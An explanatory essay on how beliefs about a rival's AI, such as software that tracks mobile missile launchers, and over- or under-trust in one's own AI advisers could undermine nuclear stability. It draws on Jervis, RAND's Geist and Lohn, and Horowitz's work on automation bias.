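# Perceived and actual AI capability as a source of nuclear instability

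## Deterrence depends on what a rival believes

Artificial intelligence (AI) may make nuclear war more likely even before it works well, because governments act on what they believe a rival's AI can do. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn make this argument in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their main example is software that searches for hidden missile launchers. Leaders who believe such software can find their launchers have reason to be afraid, whether or not it can.

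Deterrence means threatening retaliation to dissuade an adversary from attacking one's own country or its allies. Between nuclear powers, the threat depends on the weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after that strike a second-strike capability. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's weapons, especially its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. The better one side becomes at counterforce, the less the other can count on its second strike. As weapons grew more accurate, missiles in fixed silos became easier to destroy, so the nuclear powers also put missiles on submarines or on mobile launchers, which are road or rail vehicles that survive by moving and hiding. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering an all-out attack. Geist and Lohn describe this condition, known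 as mutual assured destruction, as one that both powers hoped to escape rather than a strategy that either chose.

Strategic stability is a situation in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or race to build arms. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without seriously fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns confrontations like those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, when leaders are afraid to look weak and moving forces as a signal can set off an escalation nobody wanted. Arms-race stability requires that, over the longer run, neither side have a military advantage worth exploiting. These aims conflict because a promise of huge, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack but is very dangerous in a crisis.

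Deterrence depends on what people believe, so the same arsenal and promise of retaliation can deter a rival without reassuring an ally. Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, reckoned that American retaliation needed only five per cent credibility to deter the Russians, but ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans.

### Jervis on cost and probability

The political scientist Robert Jervis spent much of his career studying how such beliefs form and go wrong. When he began, the leading theories of international politics explained what states did by their military and economic strength. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, whom Jervis mentored, wrote in Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, a collection of tributes, that he departed from these theories by treating perceptions of power as equally important, perhaps more so. The RAND argument shares ideas with Jervis's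 work, but Geist and Lohn's reference list does not include him. It does include Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist whose writing Jervis (2020), in *How I Got Here*, called a lodestar for his own.

One actor deters another, according to Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, an article of 1982/83, by convincing him that the punishment he can expect outweighs what he stands to gain. The expected punishment has two parts: how much it would hurt, and how likely it is to come. In symbols, deterrence holds when

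p × C > V

where V is the value that the challenger sees in acting, C is the cost of the punishment as the challenger sees it, and p is the probability that the challenger gives to its coming. All three are the challenger's beliefs. A state can count its own missiles correctly and still misjudge whether it is deterring anyone.

Jervis gives historical examples of errors in each term. Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. In the 1960s American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam believable, but the North was willing to fight the war they threatened. Japan's leaders in 1941 were certain that attacking Pearl Harbor would mean war with the United States. But many of them expected a limited war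 and then a settlement, because they thought the stakes were too low for an all-out American effort. American leaders did not address this belief because they did not know about it.

V can also be larger than the deterring state supposes. Governments tend to picture a challenger that is tempted by gains and can live with the status quo if deterred. Japan in the autumn of 1941 and China in the autumn of 1950 instead expected grave losses if they did nothing, and they acted knowing that some kind of war would follow. The same logic applies to a nuclear power that fears losing its second-strike capability, since the value of acting would include saving its weapons.

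Jervis thought that misjudged credibility probably caused more failures of deterrence than misjudged values, but he did not insist on it. He wrote that scholars knew "remarkably little" about how people form and change their estimates of credibility. He could not say whether a reputation for resolve belongs to a leader, a regime or a country, or how fast it fades.

### The spiral model

Jervis's book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) deals at length with mistakes about intentions. Suppose a state arms because it is afraid. Its neighbour sees forces that could be used to attack and arms in response, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to be afraid. Jervis wrote, in a passage that NonZero Newsletter reproduces, that states seeking the means to defend themselves "get too much and too little". They get too much because the same forces would allow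 aggression, and too little because the neighbour's response leaves them less safe.

MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 course notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, contrast two ways that one state's attempt to improve another's behaviour can backfire. In the spiral model, the first state threatens or punishes the other, which becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. In the deterrence model, the first state makes concessions, and the other concludes that threats work. The spiral model recommends conciliation and the deterrence model firmness, so a government that picks the wrong one makes matters worse. Which model fits depends largely on whether the other state is an aggressor, and also on whether it sees itself as one.

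One psychological explanation for spirals is that leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is. Because they think circumstances forced it on them and assume the other side knows this, they mistake the other side's fear for malice. Geist and Lohn describe a nuclear case in which each superpower wanted to be able to disarm the other if an attack seemed imminent. Forces for that purpose look much like forces for an unprovoked first strike, and officials in both capitals feared that the other side might be preparing to start a nuclear war.

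Some arms races arise from real competition for security, not misunderstanding. A second set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare uses "security dilemma" for such conflicts and "spiral model" for those that misperception feeds. Jervis started with a strong bias towards deterrence as an explanation of the Cold War and grew more sympathetic to the spiral model as he read more history. In 2020, after half a century of studying the question, he still called his conclusions "fluid".

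In later mathematical work, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguished three things that the word "misperception" tends to conflate: uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, imperfect observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what it believes about oneself. Any of these can produce conflict. The distinction matters for AI because a government can be uncertain about what a rival's system can do without being mistaken about it.

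### Why errors last

Jervis gave several reasons to doubt that governments will discover their mistakes, even with so much at stake. The simplest is overconfidence. When experimenters asked people for a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right figure, most people's ranges contained it only 75 per cent of the time. In another study, a little clinical training made people worse at judging others' psychological states, because they now thought they could detect all sorts of peculiar conditions. People also refused to accept that simple computer programs beat experts at tasks such as selecting graduate students (AI advisers raise a different problem, too much trust in a machine). Jervis thought statesmen similarly overrate their ability to read subtle clues to a rival's intentions.

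People also fit new facts to old beliefs. Without noticing, they ignore a report that contradicts what they think or reinterpret it to fit, so each event seems to confirm their view independently. Jervis did not regard this as simple stupidity. He quoted the scientist Michael Polanyi, who found the laws of nature contradicted in his laboratory every hour and attributed it to experimental error, since a researcher who took every anomaly seriously would get nothing done. Leaders who turned out to be right had usually ignored contrary evidence too. But the habit means that a rival's behaviour may not correct a government's misjudgment as quickly as people often assume. Most evidence is ambiguous enough to fit the original belief, and the correction may come only after the situation is out of control.

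Other errors, which Jervis called motivated errors, last because they are useful to the people who make them. Japan's belief in a limited war was probably at least partly motivated. Its leaders found the American demands intolerable, and only a short war offered a way out, so they came to expect one without closely examining whether they could win it. Pointing out such an error may achieve little, because the belief comes from the policy it appears to justify.

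### Britain and the German bomber

In Jervis's most detailed example of motivated error, the mistaken party held back. Throughout the 1930s, British leaders feared that Germany would wipe out London at the start of a war. They overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, having simply extrapolated from the few raids on London in the First World War. Although much of British policy depended on this estimate, nobody produced a competing study or tried another method.

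The British also misread the purpose of the German air force, which was mainly to support ground troops. According to Jervis, it had no doctrine, plans or aircraft for strategic bombardment, the bombing of an enemy's cities and industry, and the air campaign of 1940 was an improvisation. He acknowledged that the historian Williamson Murray partly disagreed. German exaggeration fed the fear, but Jervis thought the gap between belief and fact was too wide for German deception to be the main explanation. He looked instead at who in Britain found the belief useful.

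The Royal Air Force produced and analysed much of the intelligence. Its existence as a separate service rested on the idea that bombing could decide wars. If it had recognised that the German air force mainly supported the army, someone might have asked whether the RAF should do the same. For the same reason, it resisted the idea that fighters could stop bombers. Civilians, especially the defence minister Sir Thomas Inskip, saw that fighters now could.

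The estimates also suited politicians who wanted to appease Hitler, because the prospect of such a terrible war made conciliation seem sensible. The threat from the air also justified spending on the air force, which left little for an army that might have tied Britain to France. Opponents of appeasement thought Hitler was highly aggressive, so they expected him to build the most frightening air force he could. A large German air force supported their case for a large British one, and they took it as evidence of aggressive intent, since Germany did not need so many aircraft for its defence. Because the figures suited both camps, neither had much reason to check them.

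The belief made British leaders more cautious. Jervis called this self-deterrence, in which a state holds back for fear of a threat it has largely imagined. He wrote that "the fact of deterrence far outran the German policy of deterrence". By his account, the imagined threat restricted Britain's freedom of action and eventually undermined its security.

The British case supports the claim that a capability need not exist to change what a rival does. But it complicates the argument about AI because it also shows that an overrated capability can restrain a rival as well as provoke it. Anyone who predicts that a rival will panic has to explain why it would not back down. The answer may depend partly on what the feared weapon threatens. The British feared for their cities, which made war look worse and waiting look better. A government that fears for its retaliatory weapons may see waiting as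 dangerous, which would put it closer to Japan's position in 1941.

### Minuteman and "superiority"

However, Jervis did not think that a state's fear for its weapons had to provoke conflict. When he wrote the article, Americans were arguing about the Minuteman missiles that the United States kept in underground silos. New Soviet missiles carried several warheads, each with its own target, so a small part of the Soviet force could in principle destroy much of the American force. Some analysts concluded that Soviet leaders might start a war hoping to dominate the world or, more probably, strike first in a crisis that was going badly for them.

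Jervis suspected that this scenario was a myth. The calculations assumed that the Soviet Union could fire a coordinated salvo of hundreds of missiles, which nobody had ever done, and that everything would work in the middle of a nuclear war. They applied accuracy figures from test ranges to flights over other parts of the earth, where gravity varies differently. They also left out politics, since a Soviet leader would have had to trust that the Americans would keep sparing Soviet cities after losing the exchange of strikes on missiles. Jervis wrote that no decision-maker had ever accepted uncertainties as grave as those of a first strike.

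Geist and Lohn, writing later, take it as settled that accurate weapons long ago undermined the survivability of missile silos. But Jervis's doubts about coordination and about how the other side would respond do not depend on accuracy, and they apply to any plan to destroy a whole nuclear force in a single strike.

Jervis expected the fear to make Americans timid. Those who believed the calculations would avoid confrontations and back away from commitments, and Soviet gains would then seem to confirm that the Soviet advantage was real. He saw this too as self-deterrence. He knew the official calculations firsthand because he had become a consultant to the CIA in 1978 and read many of the classified studies. He found the thinking in them superficial and still tied to a notion of military victory that he believed nuclear weapons had made obsolete.

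Some of those who wanted more missiles accepted that nuclear "superiority" had no military meaning, but argued that Soviet leaders believed in it and would be bolder if they thought they had it. Jervis saw little evidence that Soviet leaders believed in it. But if American leaders thought the Soviets did, they would give way more readily, and Moscow would gain a bargaining advantage that the missiles themselves had not provided. The worst result would be a campaign for more arms that convinced the public of Soviet superiority but failed to convince it to pay for the missiles, since this would magnify, if not create, the danger the campaigners were warning about.

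He returned to the point in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), where he called such arguments for superiority "self-perpetuating". Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist and his former student, saw the same pattern three decades later. In Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* on the book, she pointed out that the first Trump administration condemned Russia for a supposed strategy of escalating to force the other side to back down, then adopted essentially the same strategy, saying it needed "to correct Russian misperceptions of advantage".

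## Geist and Lohn's argument that AI need only seem capable

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 to ask how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. At the first, in Santa Monica, 16 people worked through imagined crises such as a collapsing North Korea attacking its neighbours. Nineteen people attended the second, in San Francisco. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that AI could find and track a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on using AI to make realistic fakes, disagreed because it expected states to be able to fool the software. Fifteen people attended the third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, including Army and State Department officials.

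Opinions fell into three camps. Complacents thought tasks like tracking launchers would remain too hard for AI because of too little data and too many decoys. Alarmists thought AI would make existing forces vulnerable or otherwise upset the nuclear balance. Subversionists focused mainly on how easily an enemy could trick an AI system. A state that knew how to hide from a rival's tracking software could trust its deterrent again, but one that thought it could fool a rival's warning system might see a chance to attack.

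These were the opinions of at most fifty people, and Geist and Lohn did not count how many held each view. They suspected that they had heard too little from Complacents, because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues. In the body of the paper, they attribute to Alarmists the claim that AI need only seem effective to be destabilising, but in the summary they make the claim themselves, writing that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing".

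A nuclear power's second-strike capability depends largely on weapons that its enemies cannot find. A government may come to believe that a rival's AI can find them by combining data from many sensors. It cannot check how well the software works, and it cannot be sure that the rival won't use it for an attack, even if the rival has no intention of doing so. Geist and Lohn argue that the government then has reasons to strike first, to build more weapons, or to adopt launch under attack, which means firing its missiles on warning of an incoming strike, before the strike can destroy them. *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), a shorter article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, applies the same reasoning to submarines.

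A rival whose AI is overestimated may have little wish to correct the mistake. Geist and Lohn cite the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who thought that force is most effective when others know about it but its owner does not flaunt it. Their argument allows for the self-deterrence that Jervis described, in which a frightened government may give way in a crisis before anyone has threatened it.

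Countries also differ in how much they depend on hidden launchers. Russia and China have missiles on trucks, the United States does not, and Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. A country with submarines safely at sea could lose every launcher on land and still retaliate. Countries with few other weapons likely to survive should therefore be most afraid of tracking software.

### Hitting a moving launcher

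To illustrate the problem, Geist and Lohn used Brien Alkire and Jim Powers's RAND model of attacks on mobile launchers. RAND had not published the model, so outsiders could not check its assumptions. The model accounted for limits on sensors, image processing, the speed of weapons and the radius within which they destroy a target.

The main difficulty is that a launcher can move while the weapon is in flight. At 30 kilometres an hour (an assumed speed, not RAND's), it could travel 5 kilometres in any direction during a ten-minute flight, so the attacker would have to cover a circle of about 79 square kilometres. A two-minute flight would reduce the distance to 1 kilometre and the circle to about 3 square kilometres.

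In the RAND model, covering one launcher after a ten-minute flight took three 475-kiloton W88 warheads, which American submarines carry on Trident missiles, or five 100-kiloton W76s. Twenty launchers would therefore need 60 W88s or 100 W76s. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could cover a launcher. At flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough, and a threat to use them is much easier to believe.

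So the attacker would need weapons very close to the launchers as well as good AI, and even then each chance to attack would last only minutes. Geist and Lohn thought this would pressure the attacker to take any chance it got. A country that saw such weapons gathering near its borders might also decide that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn suggested verifiable agreements to keep these weapons a certain distance from the launchers.

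This result limits how much a belief about AI can matter by itself. Weapons near a border are easier to see than software, so a government that finds none there has a reason to doubt that an attack is possible, however good it thinks the rival's software is. A limit on basing weapons there would give it that reason without anyone having to inspect the software.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much a mistaken belief could matter. Suppose a country has 20 launchers, each with the same independent chance, s, of surviving a first strike. The chance that none survives is (1 − s)²⁰.

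| Chance that each launcher survives | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that three or fewer survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 0.08% | 11% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% | 98% |

Suppose that 30 per cent is the true figure but the defender believes it is 5 per cent. An attack would have about one chance in 1,250 of destroying every launcher, but the defender would think the chance was better than one in three. The defender might adopt launch under attack. If it built more launchers instead, it would need about 139 before it believed the risk was as low as the actual risk with 20. Its rival would see it expand its nuclear forces sevenfold for no obvious reason.

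Even if the attacker also believed the 5 per cent figure, it would expect a 64 per cent chance that at least one launcher would survive to fire back. That risk could deter the attacker, even though the 5 per cent figure terrifies the defender. This should reassure the defender, but only if it trusts the attacker to make the same calculation and to be cautious.

Missile defences would increase the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation. If each launcher carries one missile with one warhead and the attacker can reliably shoot down three missiles, it can leave up to three launchers intact and still escape. At the true survival rate of 30 per cent, its chance of escaping rises from 0.08 per cent to 11 per cent. At a survival rate of 5 per cent, it is almost certain to escape. A government that overrates both a rival's AI and its missile defences will therefore be much more frightened than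 one that overrates only the AI.

The example also assumes that the launchers survive or perish independently, which may be wrong. An attacker might catch them all before they leave their bases, or discover a pattern in their movements that reveals where they all are. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker can destroy them all in one of these ways, and that otherwise each launcher has a one-in-three chance of surviving. The average survival rate is still 30 per cent, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.08 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the launchers always survived or perished together, that chance would be 70 per cent.

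Building more launchers would barely reduce this 10 per cent risk. The defender would need another kind of weapon, or another way of hiding the ones it has. The defender can also benefit, because a decoy that fools the software once may fool it everywhere.

### What Russia and China believe

Geist and Lohn wrote that Russia and China both "appear to believe" that the United States is trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. Their evidence for this is thin. They describe a heated debate in Russian military journals about the country's vulnerability, but the one article they cite from it describes the idea of a non-nuclear disarming strike as dubious in its title. They cite no Chinese sources.

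It is reasonable to believe that the United States is trying to find its rivals' mobile missiles. In the late 1980s a US project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, sought to use the AI of the time to plan attacks by B-2 bombers on Soviet mobile missiles. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the strategist Paul Bracken wrote that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in the search. But a country can know that a rival is looking for its launchers without believing that the rival can find them.

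Other writers make similar claims about perception. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, concluded that a rival's investment in AI, even outside the nuclear field, could make a state fear for its future second-strike capability. They found it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear use. Zatsepina's (2025) study of Russian ideas about deterrence, *Waltzing into uncertainty*, cites James Johnson's view that the perceived purpose of AI matters more than its technical capacity. Like the RAND paper, both works rely on expert judgement and conceptual analysis, so their agreement adds little evidence about what governments believe.

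The weapons Russia has chosen to build are more revealing. In November 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a secret slide about an underwater drone called Status-6. The nuclear-powered drone would carry an enormous thermonuclear warhead to the American coast, navigating around defences on its own. Geist and Lohn read it as a last resort for a government that feared losing its other weapons, while Western observers took it for a doomsday machine. More than a decade later, people still disputed whether the system, now called Poseidon, existed.

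Geist and Lohn saw the same fear behind Russia's Sarmat, a large silo-based missile with several warheads. Around 2000, Russia had planned to scrap its old missiles of this type and rely on mobile ones. By their account, Russian leaders then grew anxious about American threats to the mobile launchers and turned towards launch under attack. Western strategists generally consider missiles like Sarmat destabilising because they are well suited to a first strike and vulnerable to one.

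Geist and Lohn inferred these motives from the weapons. Moscow also worried about American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, so Sarmat is evidence of how a state may behave when it fears for its launchers, but not that AI was the cause. Mozyr, the system meant to protect Sarmat's silos by making incoming warheads explode slightly too far away, predates the worry about American AI. Soviet engineers were developing it in the 1980s, when they were worried about a different American project.

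### The Soviet response to Star Wars

Geist and Lohn use missile defence as their example of a technology that can feed an arms race even if it does not work. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. It never produced a workable defence, as Pavel Podvig (2013), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has pointed out.

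Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee. Soviet leaders quickly accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate, but Soviet experts did not greatly overrate the technology. A commission under Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

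The defence industry pushed for a matching effort anyway. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large programmes, one for ground-based defences and one for space-based systems. Many of the projects in them predated Reagan's speech, and relabelling them probably helped their designers get funding. Officials who worried that missile defences were destabilising had no alternative to offer. Like the RAF in the 1930s, the industry gained from the threat, but this build-up went ahead despite a fairly accurate estimate. Correcting a government's beliefs about a rival's technology may therefore not be enough to stop an arms race.

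Soviet leaders became more confident once they had cheap ways to defeat SDI. After the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Politburo asked for countermeasures, and by July 1987 it had a detailed set. Missiles could burn their engines for less time, rotate to spread the heat of a laser, or split into many targets early in flight, and other weapons could attack the defence's satellites. Most of these countermeasures used proven technology. The Soviet Union never deployed the missile countermeasures, but the plans allowed its leaders to pursue arms reductions and, in 1987, to stop insisting on limits to SDI.

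Some of the projects continued after the threat had passed. In 1990, Soviet engineers twice flew a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences. Russia tested it again in 2004, this time in response to new American plans.

The episode supports the prediction that a feared technology leads to more weapons even if it never works, but not the prediction of a first strike. Soviet leaders had years to respond to a defence that their experts did not expect before the end of the century. An improvement in tracking software could come faster, but the sensors and nearby weapons it needs would still take time to build.

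### Finding a launcher is not destroying it

Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that AI will make a disarming strike feasible. An attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, send their positions to its weapons, and hit them before they moved, all while the defender tried to hide them. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, thinks so much could go wrong that the attacker "is likely to think twice".

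Submarines are even harder to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that seawater blocks radar almost completely, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. A defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker. Since one boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, an attacker that missed even one boat could not expect a meaningful victory. Winter-Levy acknowledged that submarines can go through periods of vulnerability. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

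Geist became more doubtful about tracking. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote in *Military Deception* that misdirection technologies seemed to be beating attempts to see everything on the battlefield. Geist's 2023 book gives theoretical reasons, which Herbert Lin (2025) explains in a review. Sensor data may be wrong, or an enemy may have planted it, and an analyst cannot tell from the data alone which parts to ignore. As data is added, the computing needed to process it also grows faster than computing power can. Lin notes that the computing limit applies to the worst cases and that an approximate answer may often be enough. But an approximate answer is less useful to an attacker who has to find every launcher.

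The book also points out that defenders will respond. They know their own forces better than an attacker does and can test ways of hiding them. Geist thinks AI would help defenders most, for instance by faking radar signals and images. Another reviewer, Çise Karadeniz (2025), reports that he calls such systems "fog-of-war machines". But he has not given up the claim about perception. According to the publisher's summary, *Deterrence under uncertainty* argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

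Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks the technical objections will weaken. In his view, disarming strikes have been too expensive, not physically impossible, and AI could make the necessary satellites, underwater drones and interceptors much cheaper to design and build. For example, if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. That advantage would shift to the side with interceptors if AI cut their price to $100,000 each while the rival still paid $1 million per missile. He expects this to be possible by the mid-2030s for a country with a large lead in AI. That depends on how much of the cost of military hardware is intellectual work, and on the rival not catching up.

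Even so, Pimpale agrees with Geist and Lohn that AI need only seem capable to cause instability. He expects that, before anyone has built the systems, governments that fear such a lead will enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching on warning.

The technical doubts better explain why an attacker would hold back than why a defender would stay calm. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who gave the interview with Winter-Levy, asked whether a president would accept an AI's claim to know "with 100% certainty" where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president who doubted the claim would probably not attack, but that doubt would reassure Chinese leaders only if they knew about it.

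Countermeasures have a similar weakness, since the defender may not know whether its decoys fool software it has never seen. But it does know that the attacker cannot be sure of defeating them. Horowitz expects countries that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. If so, the most frightened governments would be the most likely to react badly.

### Is a nearly effective system worse?

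Geist and Lohn also suggest that a "nearly effective" system might be more dangerous than one that already works. The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made a new capability possible, when mistakes and misunderstandings were most likely. They expected the danger to fall as the technology improved or people learned its limits.

The claim seems wrong if the danger is that someone will want to strike first. An attacker who leaves each of 20 launchers a 5 per cent chance of survival has a 64 per cent chance of facing retaliation, while one who can destroy them all does not face that risk. The defender also has more reason to fire early as it expects to lose more of its force. A system that works would therefore strengthen both the attacker's incentive to strike and the defender's incentive to fire early.

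The claim is more convincing about misjudgment. If a system clearly works or fails, the two governments should have similar opinions of it. If its performance is somewhere in between, one might reasonably estimate a survival rate of 30 per cent for the weapons under attack and the other 5 per cent, although total loss is about 450 times as likely at the lower rate. An attack with a nearly effective system is also more likely to leave both countries in ruins, because some of the victim's weapons would probably survive. And a government that sees the system improving may decide that its own position will only get worse, as Japan's government did in 1941.

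However, a system that does not yet work gives the defender time to find countermeasures, as the Soviet Union did. It also gives its owner good reason to hold back, unless the owner thinks it works better than it does.

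## Too much or too little trust in one's own AI

A state can also misjudge its own AI. Geist and Lohn worried mainly that a rival would overestimate software that tracks launchers. For decision support systems, which advise human decision-makers but don't control weapons, they thought the greater danger was that the user would trust the software too much. Such a system might estimate whether a rival is preparing an attack, or predict how the rival would respond to a threat. A government that trusts bad advice could start a war over something its rival has not done.

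### An AI adviser

Geist and Lohn thought the United States was unlikely to give AI direct control of its missiles, but they expected leaders to start trusting its advice because it had succeeded at other things. DeepMind's AlphaGo program had recently beaten the world champion at the board game Go, and the company was already working on StarCraft, a computer game in which players build and supply armies. If AI could play parts of military wargames better than any person by 2040, commanders would probably value its suggestions at least as highly as a human adviser's. People were also getting used to AI choosing their driving routes and helping to schedule their meetings. Some workshop participants could not imagine anyone letting a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, and the participants who could imagine it seemed to be younger.

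Success at these tasks is little evidence of how well an AI adviser would perform in a nuclear war, because no two countries have ever fought one. Developers would have to train and test the adviser on simulations and exercises, which may contain mistaken assumptions. Geist and Lohn pointed out that human advisers have no experience of nuclear war either. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions about such a war from people as well as machines.

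Nuclear war also differs from everyday tasks in that the enemy wants the AI adviser to be wrong. The enemy might hack the system, tamper with its training data, or behave in ways meant to mislead it. Developers can test the system only against the tricks they think of.

An advisory system can mislead its users even without enemy interference. James Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020) gives the example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn of an American surprise attack. According to Johnson, its input data were often biased, and its results made the Kremlin more afraid that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike.

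Even good advice could be dangerous if it made leaders bolder. Geist and Lohn suggested that a state that trusted its ability to predict escalation might risk provocations it would have avoided had it been less certain.

They also warned that a rival might strike first because it wrongly believed it could fool the adviser and so avoid retaliation. This could happen even if the adviser's owner trusted it exactly as much as it deserved.

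### Horowitz's three stages

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes three stages in the relationship between how well people think a technology works and how well it actually works.

At first, people expect too much. Horowitz calls this the automation bias period, after the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own better evidence. His military example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in two friendly-fire accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) explain in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that the system's automated tracking and identification failed, and that its operators usually relied on the automatic settings.

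Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability. Leaders who overrate their surveillance may take more risks in a crisis, and officers who overrate a warning system may believe a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Horowitz fears that an officer with more trust in the system would have passed the warning on.

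People disappointed by a technology early on may trust it too little even as it improves, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature when the American Civil War began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew, which probably made their army less effective. A nuclear-armed military might similarly reject software that could have exposed a false alarm or given leaders more time to think. Jervis had described a similar reluctance in people who would not accept that simple computer programs could beat experts.

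Too little trust can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

In the last stage, calibration, people have learned from experience roughly what the technology can and cannot do. Horowitz expects people at this stage to be least likely to misuse it or reject it without good reason.

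The RAND workshop participants also thought the risk was greatest just after a new capability appears. Horowitz adds that people may still distrust a system after it has become reliable, so better technology alone does not remove the risk. He thinks the worst case is a system that is exciting enough to deploy but still has serious safety problems. Rapid progress could shorten this risky period, but it could also make experience go out of date, since an officer who knows the weaknesses of one version may not know those of the next.

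### Does experience lead to calibration?

Horowitz calls his model "notional" and acknowledges that some technologies do not follow it. DVD and MP3 players, for example, improved steadily, and expectations rose with them. Early accidents can also turn an organisation against a technology altogether. A small trust gap may even be useful, because an officer who slightly underrates a good warning system is more likely to check its reports.

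The process may also not end in calibration. In their 2023 paper, Horowitz and Kahn described a similar sequence that ended in a stable form of overconfidence. This fits earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate, which gave them little practice in doubting it, than with one whose accuracy varied.

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a reliable warning system's alarms can be mostly false, which is a serious problem. Suppose that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, and that a warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm once every ten years. Over 1,000 years it would give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so each alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance would rise to about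 9 per cent. Officers could then work with the system for decades without seeing a false alarm, but its next alarm would still be ten times as likely to be false as real.

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so an alarm is more credible. But how much more credible depends on what the rival's leaders intend, which no one can determine from the system's past record.

### Experiments on automation bias

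The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), whose findings Horowitz quotes, compared people doing a monitoring task with and without an automated aid. People with the aid, which was very reliable but not perfect, did worse than people without it. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were completely reliable. Keeping a person in charge therefore does not ensure that someone will catch the machine's errors.

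To study who is most likely to rely on AI, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

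People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The figure rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

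The result supports the idea that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI more. It is weaker evidence that experts are well calibrated. Experts changed their answers even less often than beginners, who supposedly trusted AI too little, and these figures do not separate following good advice from following bad advice. Very few participants were experts, since only 25 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Most participants also got just over half of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so taking advice may have been sensible.

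In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey of the public. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public did. They changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still undergoing testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggested that their military education might be part of the reason.

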